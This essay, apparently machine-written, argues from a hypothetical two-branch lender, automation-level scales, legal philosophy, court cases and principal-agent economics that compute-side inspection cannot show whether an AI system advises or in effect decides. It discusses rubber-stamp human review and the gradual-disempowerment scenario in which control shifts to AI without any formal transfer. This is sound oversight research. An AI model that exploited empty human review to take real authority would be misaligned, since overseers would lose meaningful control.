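# Why the same AI output can count as advice or as a decision

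## Two offices that receive the same AI output

Many organisations now have an employee review an AI system's output before deciding a case. The system might score a loan application or draft a ruling on an insurance claim, and the employee then approves, changes or rejects the result. The same software can serve as an adviser or effectively make the decision, depending largely on what the employee does.

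In a hypothetical example, two branches of a lender send the same 1,000 loan applications to the same model in one week. For each application, the model estimates the probability of default and recommends approval or refusal. Both branches receive identical results, with 700 applicants recommended for approval and 300 for refusal. Real branches would have different customers, but this example keeps the model, its inputs and its outputs the same.

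In branch A, a loan officer opens each file, reads the payslips and bank statements, looks at the AI's recommendation and forms a view. In branch B, the officer works through a queue on a screen and clicks "accept" 1,000 times. Under the lender's manual, the loan officer makes the decision in both branches.

The *output* is what the AI system produces for a case, here the probability and the recommendation. The *act* is what finally happens, which here means that the lender either pays out the money or sends a letter of refusal. The *reviewer* is the person who receives the output and can accept, change or reject it. By this definition, the officer in branch B is a reviewer even if the officer doesn't actually review the output.

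*Delegation* means leaving a class of decisions to another agent, whether by rule or by habit. The lender could delegate by rule, for instance by telling staff to pay out automatically whenever the estimated probability of default is under 2%. Branch B has delegated by habit, because its officer got used to clicking without any written instruction to leave loan decisions to the model.

How much this difference matters to applicants depends on whether the model makes mistakes. Suppose an applicant is self-employed and the model has treated one month of low income as typical. The officer in branch A has the tax return and may well approve the loan, while branch B sends the refusal letter. If the model makes no such mistake in any of the 1,000 cases, branch A's officer might agree with every recommendation, and both branches would lend to the same 700 people. The branches would still differ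 in what each officer would have done with a bad recommendation, but their lending records wouldn't show it.

An inspector might have full access to the data centre where the model runs but be unable to observe either branch. *Compute-side evidence* is whatever this inspector can learn from the chips, their power use, the workloads they run, the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it responds) and the record of inputs and outputs. The inspector finds the same weights, the same 1,000 runs and the same log for both branches. How long each officer spent before clicking is a different kind of evidence because it concerns the person.

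Arrangements like these already exist at scale. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) is a working draft whose first author is a former acting head of the US national bank regulator. It reports that the bank DBS has AI agents drafting corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. (AI agents can take actions through software tools as well as produce text.) The draft also reports that every week the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 agent-written code changes after human review. Neither figure shows whether the human review resembles the review at branch A or at branch B.

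### Levels of automation

Engineers were describing divisions of labour like these long before language models. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms, and asked how the operator's job changes as the computer takes over more of it. They developed a ten-step scale of "levels of automation", which runs from the human doing everything to the computer deciding and acting on its own, ignoring the human.

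The two branches fall in the middle of the scale. As worded in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), the computer at level 4 "suggests one alternative". At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6 it "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

The same program can produce the same suggestion at levels 5 and 6. At level 5 the system carries out the suggestion only after a person agrees, while at level 6 it does so unless a person objects in time. Someone who saw only the suggestions couldn't tell which level the system was at, because the levels differ in the human's role. The scale has described the human and the machine together from the start.

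Parasuraman and colleagues also split the work into four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and allowed each its own level of automation. Describing the lender's work function by function helps show how its two branches differ. In both, the model analyses the application and picks an action, but in branch A a person then gathers and analyses the evidence again.

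Scales of this kind are still in use. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a study of where software developers set limits on AI autonomy, uses a five-level version ordered by who decides and who acts. At the fourth level, the AI decides and acts by default, but the developer can veto it. The study uses this single scale instead of the four-function model because it makes very different programming tasks comparable. That is a fair reason, but the single scale loses detail that would help separate our two branches.

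*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) goes furthest in defining autonomy by the human's role. It names its five levels after what the user does: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that this role can change while the agent's abilities stay the same, the paper describes one imaginary agent at each level, with the same model, tools, computer and request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At the first level, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. By the third, the agent writes the plan and carries it out, while the user comments and asks for changes.

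Feng and colleagues, however, treat the level as a design decision that the developer makes when building the agent. The two branches complicate that view. The developer designed one product, with one screen and one "accept" button, and made the loan officer an approver in both places. Both branches are at level 5 on the ten-step scale. After the design was finished, the officers in the two branches carried out the role differently. Feng and colleagues are aware of this difficulty and list meaningless approvals among the open questions at the approver's level.

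Hsu and colleagues use the same difficulty to criticize any autonomy level that a firm merely declares. They propose their own five tiers for agents in finance, T0 to T4. In their T2 example, which is close to our lender, a loan-origination agent pulls the credit record, verifies income and fills in the application, but pauses before each change to the lender's systems so that a person can approve it. They argue that if those approvals are a formality, the agent is working at a higher level of autonomy than the stated one, and that a firm's claim to a tier fails if its approval logs show reflexive acceptance. On that reasoning, branch A could keep its T2 label, but branch B would belong nearer T4, where the agent acts within set limits and no person approves anything at the time.

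Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* that the scales miss this because most of them treat action as a loop with four phases: observe, orient, decide, act. The military strategist John Boyd, who devised the loop, put nearly all of its complexity into the "orient" phase, in which a person makes sense of the situation. The scales concentrate on deciding and acting and pass over orientation. Familiar complaints about them, such as operators losing track of what is going on or trusting the machine too much, are mostly about failures of orientation. The lender fits this explanation well, since both officers complete the "decide" step in the sense that they press a button, but only the officer in branch A has oriented first.

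Manheim and Homewood write that a person whose job is to approve a decision that a computer has already settled adds "a veneer of human oversight" to what is essentially an automated process. They accept that a human in the loop can have a real role in other cases. That role can range from stepping in only when something looks wrong to making the substantive decision every time, with the AI as decision support. These arrangements can work well, but they require deliberate design and an argument that the person really exercises control.

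The scales are still useful because they distinguish a system that acts without waiting for anybody from one that waits. But they record only what the human is in a position to do, so evidence of what the human actually does has to come from elsewhere. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) make a similar point from sociology in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They suggest that authority can attach to a machine's outputs through delegation and organisational rules, even where the machine does not understand the role it fills.

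### Why the difference matters

One reason is legal, since many laws apply only when a machine decides. European data protection law, for example, has special rules for decisions "based solely on automated processing". Whether a click on "accept" takes a lender outside such rules makes a large financial difference to the lender and may matter even more to the applicant. Other laws rely on the reviewer as a safeguard. Manheim and Homewood observe that the EU's AI Act treats human oversight as an effective way to regulate AI systems, and criticize this as an assertion without evidence. They also cite legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that the human in the loop may become an "empty procedural shell".

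A second reason is that some proposed international agreements would keep certain decisions with people. The usual example is the use of nuclear weapons. States that sign will want to know whether the others are complying. An official who approves whatever the AI system proposes would meet the wording of the agreement but defeat its purpose of having a person decide.

The third reason is larger and more speculative. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose control of its own affairs without a machine revolt or a sudden jump in what machines can do. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems have always needed human labour and thought to run. Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate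 this dependence. They argue that as AI supplies more of the labour and thought, the systems will need people less, and people will then become less able to steer them.

Their account of how control moves connects this to the lender. They describe a state that relies heavily on AI, where politicians "ostensibly make the decisions" but turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Elections continue and the constitution stays the same. This is branch B's situation on the scale of a country, and it can develop through habit, as it did at branch B.

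Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put firms that keep strict human oversight at a disadvantage against firms that give it up. Similar pressure could arise within the lender. Within a month, head office would notice that branch B clears its 1,000 files in a fraction of the time branch A takes. If the two branches' loans perform about equally well, somebody will ask why branch A needs the extra hours. Branch A can then drift towards branch B's practice without anyone deciding that it should.

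Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the drift, for instance by tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. This is sensible, but the two branches show why it is hard. The lender could report 1,000 such decisions by counting only branch B, 2,000 by counting both branches, or none. The model's logs are the same for both branches, so the count has to be based on something else. Kulveit and colleagues also propose rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but they do not expect much from rules alone. The more value a firm loses by following a restriction, the stronger its incentive to delegate anyway, regardless of the law, and countries that hold back may fall behind countries that don't. They think such measures will mostly delay the drift, and that even this depends on international coordination.

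*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) disputes the mechanisms in gradual scenarios, including this hypothesis. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue more narrowly that delegation by itself does not establish disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. Head office could order branch B to start reading files, and as long as that order would work, the lender has given up less control than it seems to have. Still, one can take seriously the smaller claim that control over a class of decisions can pass to an AI system with no formal transfer, without accepting the whole forecast. In branch B, this can happen simply because a busy officer clicks a button without reading the file.

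### The thesis in outline

The thesis, which has four premises, is that inspecting data centres alone cannot reveal whether control has moved. If control can move that quietly, a regulator or treaty partner will want a way to detect it. Data centres are a tempting place to look because inspectors can count chips, and copying logs is easier than observing office habits.

1. Whether an AI system advises or decides depends on what reviewers do with its outputs, and in particular on whether their examination of a case could lead to a different act.
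2. Compute-side evidence covers the machine's side of the arrangement: chips, power use, workloads, weights, and the record of inputs and outputs.
3. Two offices can match in all of that evidence and still differ in what their reviewers do, as branches A and B do.
4. When a body of evidence is the same in two cases, nobody can use that evidence alone to tell which case is which.

Conclusion: nobody can settle from compute-side evidence alone whether an AI system advises or decides.

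## What separates advice from a decision

The wording of a sentence doesn't settle whether it is advice or an order. Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), points out that "do this" can be either. Listeners rarely confuse the two, because they can see who is speaking, to whom and on what occasion. But people who find the sentence in writing sometimes ignore the circumstances and read it as whichever suits their argument. An inspector who finds "refuse this application" in a model's log also has only the sentence, which doesn't show whether the output was advice or a decision.

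### Counsel and command

Hobbes defines a command as an instruction the speaker expects to be obeyed only because it is the speaker's will, whereas someone giving counsel argues that following it will benefit the listener. A person can therefore have a duty to obey a command, for instance after promising obedience, but has no duty to follow counsel, since anyone who ignores good counsel bears the harm. Hobbes adds one exception, which is that someone who covenants to follow counsel turns it into a command.

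Suppose a lender's model returns "refuse this application", with a note that the applicant will probably default and the lender will lose money. This is advice to the lender. Now suppose the lender signs a contract with an insurer promising to always follow the model's recommendation. The next time the model returns the same output, the loan officer has to follow it, even though the model and its output haven't changed.

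These definitions fit software awkwardly because they depend on what the speaker wants, and a credit model may not want anything. The point about the covenant still applies, since it depends only on what the recipient has promised. Hobbes also holds that whoever asks for counsel "is author of it" and so cannot justly punish the counsellor. He was writing about sovereigns and their advisers, but his reasoning gives little support to a loan officer who asks a model for a recommendation and later blames the model.

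The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart built on this chapter in a 1982 essay, translated into Spanish as *Mandatos y razones jurídicas dotadas de autoridad* (Hart, 1997). He describes two features of the reason that a commander means to give. First, it is *peremptory*, meaning that the commander wants the hearer to act on the commander's will instead of deliberating. The order is not meant even as "a very weighty consideration", since a hearer who weighs it is already deliberating. Hearers do weigh threats, but Hart treats these as a fallback for when the order alone fails. Second, the reason is *content-independent*, meaning that a commander can order many unrelated things and intend each order to count as a reason, whatever it requires. By contrast, someone who shuts a window because of the cold has an ordinary reason, which depends on what shutting the window does.

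At branch A, the output "refuse this application" gives the officer at most an ordinary reason to refuse. The officer looks for support in the file and will drop the recommendation if there is none. At branch B, the officer clicks "accept" on the recommendation without deliberating, and would have done the same if it had been the opposite. The output there works much like a command, though nobody issued one.

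Hart might still hesitate to call this authority, because he distinguishes a habit of obedience from recognising someone's words as reasons. A bored officer clicking through a queue may follow the model's recommendations without recognising them as reasons. People who do recognise someone's words as reasons may also use them as a standard for judging one another, so the model would come closer to having authority in an office where colleagues reproached anyone who departed from its recommendations.

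In *The Problem of Authority* (2006), Joseph Raz describes the problem as how "subjecting one's will to that of another" could be justified. Himma's *Just cause you're smarter than me* quotes him as saying that an authority's decision is "not just another reason to be added to the others". The decision is supposed to replace the reasons on which it depends. Suppose a credit committee weighs an applicant's income and debts and orders a refusal. An officer who weighs the order alongside the income and debts counts the income and debts twice. If the committee has authority, its order should replace them in the officer's reasoning.

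On this view, an officer who takes "refuse this application" as advice treats the question as still open, while one who takes it as authoritative treats the question as closed. Treating the output as advice is slightly more complicated, because the model has processed much of the same information as the officer. Even a careful officer risks counting that information twice, and does better to ask what the model could have missed.

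Raz also thought, in the wording quoted by *Can Raz’s Pre-Emption Thesis Survive under a Dworkinian Theory of Law* (2021), that the normal way to justify authority is to show that people will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to them by following the authority's directives than by following those reasons directly. A model that predicts defaults better than loan officers do seems to meet this test. Darwall (2011), in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, objects that better compliance is the wrong kind of reason for authority. The objection seems right, at least for the lender. A better forecast gives the officer good grounds to rely on the model, but any duty to obey it has to come from somewhere else, such as the lender's rules.

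The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Obligation and Authority* (2003) describes other critics who doubt that it is ever reasonable to exclude valid reasons from deliberation entirely. They propose that an order creates only a presumption in favour of excluding them, and that the recipient can sometimes rebut this presumption. That would describe an office where staff follow the software unless something looks badly wrong, so that an output is more than advice but less than an order. The entry also quotes Friedman's (1973) point that if people can recognise an authoritative statement only by evaluating its contents, it no longer differs from advice. Branch A's officer has to evaluate each recommendation before knowing whether to follow it, so the recommendations are advice.

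### The same words in different institutions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* notes that "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. Philosophers of language call this a difference in *force*, and Searle's *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* (1975) lists a dozen ways it can arise. One is a difference in rank between speaker and listener. A general who asks a private to clean the room is probably giving an order, while a private who asks the general is making a suggestion or a request. Likewise, "Refuse this application" is a suggestion when a trainee sends it to the head of credit, and an instruction when the head of credit sends it to the trainee.

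Some acts also need an institution. "You're fired" ends a job only if the speaker holds a position with the power to end it. Searle calls such acts *declarations*, because saying the words successfully makes them true. If the lender's system posts a refusal letter as soon as the model returns "refuse", the lender's rules give that output the effect of a declaration.

An umpire's call that a runner is out is both a factual claim and a declaration. The umpire may be wrong about what happened, but the runner is still out in the game. Searle explains that institutions need calls like this to end the argument so the next step can begin. A model's estimate that a loan applicant has a 30% chance of default is a claim that people could go on disputing. Refusing the loan ends the dispute, and the lender has to arrange for someone or something to issue that refusal.

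Searle also borrows an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes, and the two lists end up identical. If both lists say "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can fix his error by changing the word, but the shopper can't, because his mistake was in what he took. A similar check works for loans. Suppose the model returned "refuse" and the lender paid out anyway. The output was serving as the decision if staff treat the payment as an error and try to recover the money, and as advice if they only note that the officer disagreed.

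### Three tests for who decided

These accounts suggest three ways to identify the decider, which ordinary talk about "deciding" runs together.

- **Formal test.** The decider is whoever had the right to decide. This right, which may come from law, contract or an organisation's rules, is *formal authority*. (Economists contrast it with *real authority*, or effective control over the act.)
- **Causal test.** The decider is whoever's input fixed the act. To apply the test, change one input, hold everything else constant and see whether the act changes. For an AI system the measure is *dependence*: how much the probability of an act changes when the output alone changes. If a lender refuses 95% of a group of applicants when the model recommends refusal, and would refuse 5% of the same group if it recommended approval, dependence is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.
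- **Deliberative test.** The decider is whoever weighed the reasons and, by doing so, settled the matter.

All three tests have weaknesses. The formal test gives the same answer for branch A and branch B, so it misses the difference between them. The causal test can pick out things nobody would call a decider, such as a typing error. The deliberative test leaves open whether software can weigh reasons. If it can, the model may have decided branch B's loans, and otherwise nobody did.

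### Four hard cases

At level 6 on the ten-step scale, a recommendation takes effect unless a person objects in time, for example within an hour. If the officer does nothing, every recommendation goes through, whereas at our lender an officer who did nothing would stop all lending. The officer may hold formal authority throughout. But if nobody opens the file, the output determines the action and no person deliberates. An officer who reads the file and agrees also raises no objection, but does pass the deliberative test.

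A filter can have large effects without recommending anything. If 400 people apply for one job, a program might remove 360 of them before a manager carefully reads the other 40 applications and hires someone. The program's sorting then settles the result for the 360, and no person weighs their merits, although the employer keeps the formal right to reject them. The program does this without ever writing "refuse this application". As Searle observes, one can classify things by throwing them into two boxes, without saying a word.

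Suppose the program instead ranks all 400 candidates and removes nobody, and the manager reads only the top 40. The same 360 people go unread, and swapping the candidates ranked 40 and 41 would change which one gets read. But the manager could have kept reading, and made the ranking a filter by stopping at 40. A manager in another office might read all 400 in the order given, using the same ranking only as a reading order.

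The most difficult case is a reviewer who thinks carefully and always agrees with the recommendation. This reviewer passes the formal and deliberative tests, but the agreement doesn't show the result of the causal test. The reviewer might have reached the same conclusions alone, like the people Hart describes who conform to orders only because the orders match what they were already going to do. In that case, reversing the recommendations would produce a string of disagreements, and dependence would be close to zero. Or the reviewer might read each file in light of the recommendation and sincerely find reasons for whatever it proposes, in which case reversing the recommendations would reverse the conclusions. If what matters is whether an examination could have led to a different act, then despite hours of thought, this second reviewer protects an applicant from the model's mistakes no better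 than branch B's officer does.

The table shows who counts as the decider under each test.

| Case | Formal | Causal | Deliberative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect unless someone objects; nobody opens the file | Officer | AI system | No person |
| Takes effect unless someone objects; officer reads the file and agrees | Officer | Depends on whether the officer would have objected to the opposite output | Officer |
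| Filter, for the 360 people removed | Employer | AI system | No person |
| Ranked list, for the 360 people unread | Manager | AI system and the manager's stopping point | No person |
| Always agrees, having reached the same view independently | Reviewer | Reviewer | Reviewer |
| Always agrees, because the output steers the reasoning | Reviewer | AI system | Reviewer |

Which test to use depends on what someone wants to know. A rejected applicant who wants to hold somebody responsible needs the formal test. A regulator who wants more self-employed people to get loans should start with the causal test, because retraining the officers achieves little if the model determines the result. An applicant who wants to know whether anybody actually considered their case needs the deliberative test.

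### A letter with no decision behind it

Judges have disagreed about which test to apply. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a letter that a computer had generated from a template. The software was much simpler than an AI system, but the dispute was about whether anyone had made the decision that the letter appeared to announce.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, roughly $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest charges. In November 2014 his accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An officer named Celantano agreed to give Pintarich until 30 January to pay the tax, and meant to consider the interest later. To confirm this, he keyed some details into a template for bulk letters. He did not read the letter before it went out. In it, the tax office agreed to accept $839,115.43, a "payout figure" that included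 estimated interest. Celantano later testified that he hadn't expected the sentence about interest and couldn't explain how it had got there. Pintarich borrowed from a bank, which had seen the letter, and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it cancelled only part. Pintarich argued that the letter had already settled the question.

All three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but he lost two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision to cancel the interest required both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter met only the second requirement. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the power to cancel so much, and nobody else had considered the request.

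AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), a legal commentary, presents these two elements as requirements of any valid decision, but the majority accepted that they may not apply to every issue. Pintarich had cited a 2015 case in which two organisations sought permits for polo tournaments on the same beach on the same day. The local council granted one permit, and the court held that it had thereby decided to refuse the other, even without considering the refusal. The majority distinguished that case because it concerned what counts as a decision for the purposes of review. Similar reasoning might give the 360 job applicants a decision to complain about, since filling the only post means refusing everybody else, but they still wouldn't know what had ruled them out.

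In dissent, Justice Kerr looked at whether the officer, Celantano, had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had the power to cancel the interest, had the request before him, and deliberately started the process that produced the letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with an error and signs it unread. If officials could disown such letters by pointing to what they had privately thought, people and banks could not rely on the letters. Kerr also argued that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already make decisions in bulk. The majority replied that the facts were unusual and unlikely to recur often. Kerr doubted this because human and automated decision-making were becoming closely entangled.

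The majority applied a deliberative test but also required an outward act. Kerr combined formal authority with how the letter would look to an outsider. None of the judges used the causal test, which would have the awkward result of attributing the decision to the template, since its wording produced a promise that Celantano never meant to make.

It's unclear how the majority would treat an official who worked like branch B's officer. The computer produced a result Celantano didn't intend, whereas branch B's officer gets exactly the result on the screen. Such an official could claim to have concluded that the model is usually right. But the trial judge, whose findings the majority relied on, expected a decision-maker to consider the application and the reasons given for it, which branch B's officer never does.

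### The objection that nobody decided

If the majority's test excludes such cases, then nobody made a decision in them. That is hard to accept when the letters have gone out and people have acted on them. The test could also reward inattention, since an agency whose officials think less could more easily deny having decided anything. The majority could accept the result in Pintarich's case because his request remained open and the tax office could still consider it. Reconsideration is less help to a job applicant removed by a filter once somebody else has the job.

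Kerr attributes the decision to the official whose position and actions produced the letter. This makes the word "decision" less informative. A person who hears that an officer decided the case learns that someone had the power to decide it and started the process, but can't infer that anyone thought about it.

One can also look for the deliberation earlier. Suppose the head of credit spends a month testing the model before introducing the 2% rule for automatic payment. The head of credit has then weighed reasons and settled on a policy for a class of cases, though not on the outcome for any one applicant. This approach works poorly for branch B's habit, because it may have formed without anyone deliberating about it.

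*The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) takes a more practical approach, focused on public bodies in the UK. When an official acts on an AI recommendation, the public authority remains legally responsible, and Huq asks whether the official had a sufficient basis for relying on the system. English courts already expect authorities to make reasonable inquiries before deciding. Huq argues that where AI materially influences a decision, those inquiries should cover the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. How far they should go depends partly on how heavily the authority relies on the system. A court following this approach could hold an authority accountable for relying on an untested model, even if the court had not settled whether the official's click was a decision.

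## Formal authority and real authority

A company's shareholders may have the right to replace its board but often have little control over what the board does. The board may follow the top executives, who may approve whatever the divisions send them. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), Aghion and Tirole use this chain to show that formal authority need not bring real authority.

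Aghion and Tirole's explanation depends on what the boss and the subordinate each know. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's choice, but has little reason to if the subordinate knows far more and wants roughly the same things. Their argument is about people and needs some changes before it applies to a loan officer and a credit model. But it still explains how the same adviser can have a great deal of real authority or very little, depending on how much work the boss does.

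### The model step by step

The model has two parties, a *principal* who has the right to decide and an *agent* who investigates and makes proposals. (Economists use "agent" for any subordinate.) They can carry out one of several projects or none. Each project would bring the principal some profit and the agent some private benefit, such as easier work or a better career. All the projects look the same at first, and for each party at least one would be very harmful.

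1. The principal investigates. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and otherwise learns nothing. A higher E costs more time and effort.
2. The agent also investigates, and learns what every project is worth with probability e.
3. An informed agent proposes the project that the agent likes best. An uninformed agent admits it and recommends doing nothing.
4. An informed principal picks the project that is best for the principal, whatever the agent proposed. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal.

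The agent therefore has real authority when the principal has learned nothing and the agent has learned something, which happens with probability (1−E)e. Aghion and Tirole don't name this product, but in their equations it is the weight on the agent's favourite project.

Suppose the agent is an AI system with e = 0.95 and the principal is a loan officer. The table compares an officer who rarely finds out enough to judge a case with one who usually does.

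| What happens | E = 0.10 | E = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| The officer is informed and chooses | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Only the AI system is informed, and its proposal goes through | 0.855 | 0.19 |
| Neither is informed | 0.045 | 0.01 |

The AI system has real authority over 855 of 1,000 applications in one office and 190 in the other, although it is equally good in both. The difference comes entirely from E, which describes human effort. Running the model on old loans could provide an estimate of e but not of E. The officer at branch B, who never opens a file, has an E of zero, so the AI system's share there is the full 0.95.

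### Why accepting unread proposals can be rational

An officer *rubber-stamps* a proposal by approving it without an examination that could have led to a different act. In this model, rubber-stamping is often the best choice available, even though the word suggests laziness.

Suppose the principal's favourite project is worth £100 to the principal. The agent's favourite will usually be worth less to the principal, say £70 on average. Aghion and Tirole call the ratio of these values, here 0.7, the *congruence* between principal and agent, and write it as α. An uninformed principal does best to accept the agent's proposal and expect £70, because doing nothing yields £0 and choosing a project at random risks the disastrous one.

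The same reasoning determines how hard the principal should investigate. If B is the value of the principal's favourite project, the principal can expect αeB by relying on the agent. Becoming informed raises this to B, a gain of (1−αe)B, and the principal should keep investigating until the cost of a little more effort equals that gain. Principals therefore check an agent less when it is better or more congruent.

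Suppose that investigating reduces the principal's payoff by (B/2)E². The best level of effort is then E = 1−αe. With α at 0.8 and an AI system that is informed half the time, the officer chooses E = 0.60, and the system has real authority in 20% of cases. If e rises to 0.95, the officer cuts E to 0.24, and the system has real authority in 72% of cases. The system is not quite twice as likely to be informed, but its real authority more than triples because the officer sensibly investigates less.

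Aghion and Tirole also describe working conditions that reduce checking. A boss with too many subordinates has less time for each proposal. Urgency has a similar effect, and if congruence is high enough, the boss approves without checking. They mention external thesis examiners who get involved only when the thesis arrives and then usually have to accept it for lack of time. Splitting the profit among several owners can also reduce checking, since each owner gains less from checking and can hope another will do it. A reviewer with 1,000 files, one afternoon and two colleagues who will also sign faces all these conditions at once.

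Principals who accept proposals rationally still let bad ones through. Aghion and Tirole point out that overloaded principals endorse many projects that aren't the best for them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, another economic analysis, similarly finds that people will delegate some decisions to machines even when human input would improve those decisions.

A principal can keep some control without investigating everything. If one of the plausible projects would be worse than doing nothing, the principal can refuse to approve any proposal until the agent supplies checkable information that rules that project out. A loan officer could likewise reject any recommendation to lend that doesn't include a payslip proving the applicant's income. Checking the payslip takes much less time than reading the whole file, and it prevents at least one kind of mistake.

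### Where an AI system differs from a subordinate

In Aghion and Tirole's model, people put less work into a proposal if the boss will probably overrule it, so a boss who interferes less gets more initiative from subordinates. Aghion and Tirole also show that a firm does best when its bosses are somewhat overloaded, because overloaded bosses can't interfere as much. This doesn't apply to an ordinary credit model. The quality of its recommendations depends on its training and data, and doesn't improve because the officer has stopped reading files. Light supervision still saves the officer's time, but it doesn't increase initiative, so the case for it is weaker than with a human subordinate.

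The agent's preferences are also hard to translate to AI systems, because a credit model has no career to advance. But α can still measure how good the system's recommendations are for the lender, whatever the reason they fall short. For example, the developer might have trained the system to predict late payments when the lender cares about total losses.

But the lender may have little power to improve α. Employers can raise congruence through recruitment, training and rules, whereas a firm that buys a commercial AI system gets one whose priorities the vendor has already set. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, calls this "stacked delegation": the firm delegates judgement to a system, and an outside company governs the system's limits. Park gave four language models 20 business scenarios with two options each, and tested whether changes in context could reverse their recommendations.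 Two of the four were versions of the same Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards values such as safety and honesty. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even for legitimate reasons. A firm can rewrite its prompts, but it can't undo the vendor's training that way. (Park's argument doesn't cover firms that host and align their own models.)

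Another difference is that the agent in the original model admits when it has learned nothing, but a credit model may return a probability of default for every application, including ones unlike anything in its training data. An officer who accepts every output will then accept some with no real knowledge behind them. In the office where E is 0.10, this adds the 45 cases in which neither party is informed, so the AI system's output settles 900 applications instead of 855. The argument that blind acceptance is rational fails for those 45 because it depends on the proposal coming from an informed agent.

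Finally, multiplying (1−E) by e assumes that the officer and the AI system learn independently, but the officer may learn about a case mainly from the system's summary. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, note that whoever controls which evidence and alternatives people see can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. They consider approval substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and any objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice. An officer who spends an hour on a summary that leaves out the tax return may feel well informed, but cannot catch a mistake that only the tax return would reveal.

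### When the reviewer is an employee

Treating the loan officer as the principal is a simplification, since the money belongs to the lender. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to a firm with a human employee and an AI system. The firm chooses which has the final say, and the other advises.

The AI system learns what the projects are worth with a fixed probability, its *capability*, at no extra cost, and then picks the best project for the firm. The employee has to work to find out and may prefer a different project. If the AI system makes the final decision, the employee's work matters only when the system has learned nothing, so the employee works less. Athey and colleagues describe this as a temptation to "fall asleep at the wheel".

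Giving the employee the final say makes them more likely to become informed, but that likelihood still falls as the AI system becomes more capable. In a simple version of the model, the employee's probability of becoming informed is 1−c under AI authority and 1−βc under human authority, where c is the system's capability and β measures how well the firm's favourite project suits the employee. With c = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the employee is informed 20% of the time if the AI system decides and 60% of the time if the employee does. Formal authority therefore affects behaviour, because people investigate more when their own choice will stand. Yet if capability rises to 0.9, an employee with the final say is informed only 55% of the time, although their rights have not changed.

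A firm may even prefer a worse AI system. Suppose the employee's choices are worth 90% of the firm's best option. With no AI system, the employee in this version always becomes informed, and the firm gets 0.9 of the maximum. If the firm gives the final say to a system with capability 0.8, the employee's effort drops to 0.2 and the firm gets only about 0.84. The system has to reach a capability of roughly 0.89 before the firm benefits from it. Athey and colleagues also consider an "antagonistic" AI system, which the firm biases towards results the employee dislikes so that the employee will investigate to avoid them.

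These figures come from assumptions about effort, and the assumption that an unaided employee always finds the answer is generous to humans. The direction of the effect seems plausible, but only experiments on deference can show its size. If a lender declares the officer to be the decision-maker, the officer will probably give each file some extra attention, but improving the model may reduce it.

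### A minister, a judge and a machine with a title

Someone with the right to decide, even if well informed, can also hand real authority to another person by committing to follow that person's view. In *H Lavender and Son v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the local authority refused a company permission to dig for sand and gravel on good farmland, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing. The minister had a policy of refusing such appeals unless the Minister of Agriculture dropped any objection. The Minister of Agriculture still objected, so the Minister of Housing dismissed the appeal.

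The High Court in England quashed that decision. A minister may have a planning policy and may take a colleague's view into account. But Parliament had given this decision to the Minister of Housing, and the policy effectively handed it to the Minister of Agriculture whenever that minister objected. The housing minister could have read the whole file without changing the result. Even an E of 1 in the model would not have helped, because the housing minister had promised in advance not to act on the information.

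The same reasoning could apply to a public body that always follows a model's output, although the case involved no computers. The legal scholar Marion Oswald made this connection in 2018, as quoted in slides from the University of Otago. Oswald warned that a public body could be delegating its decisions illegally if its staff come to rely "unthinkingly" on an outside algorithm.

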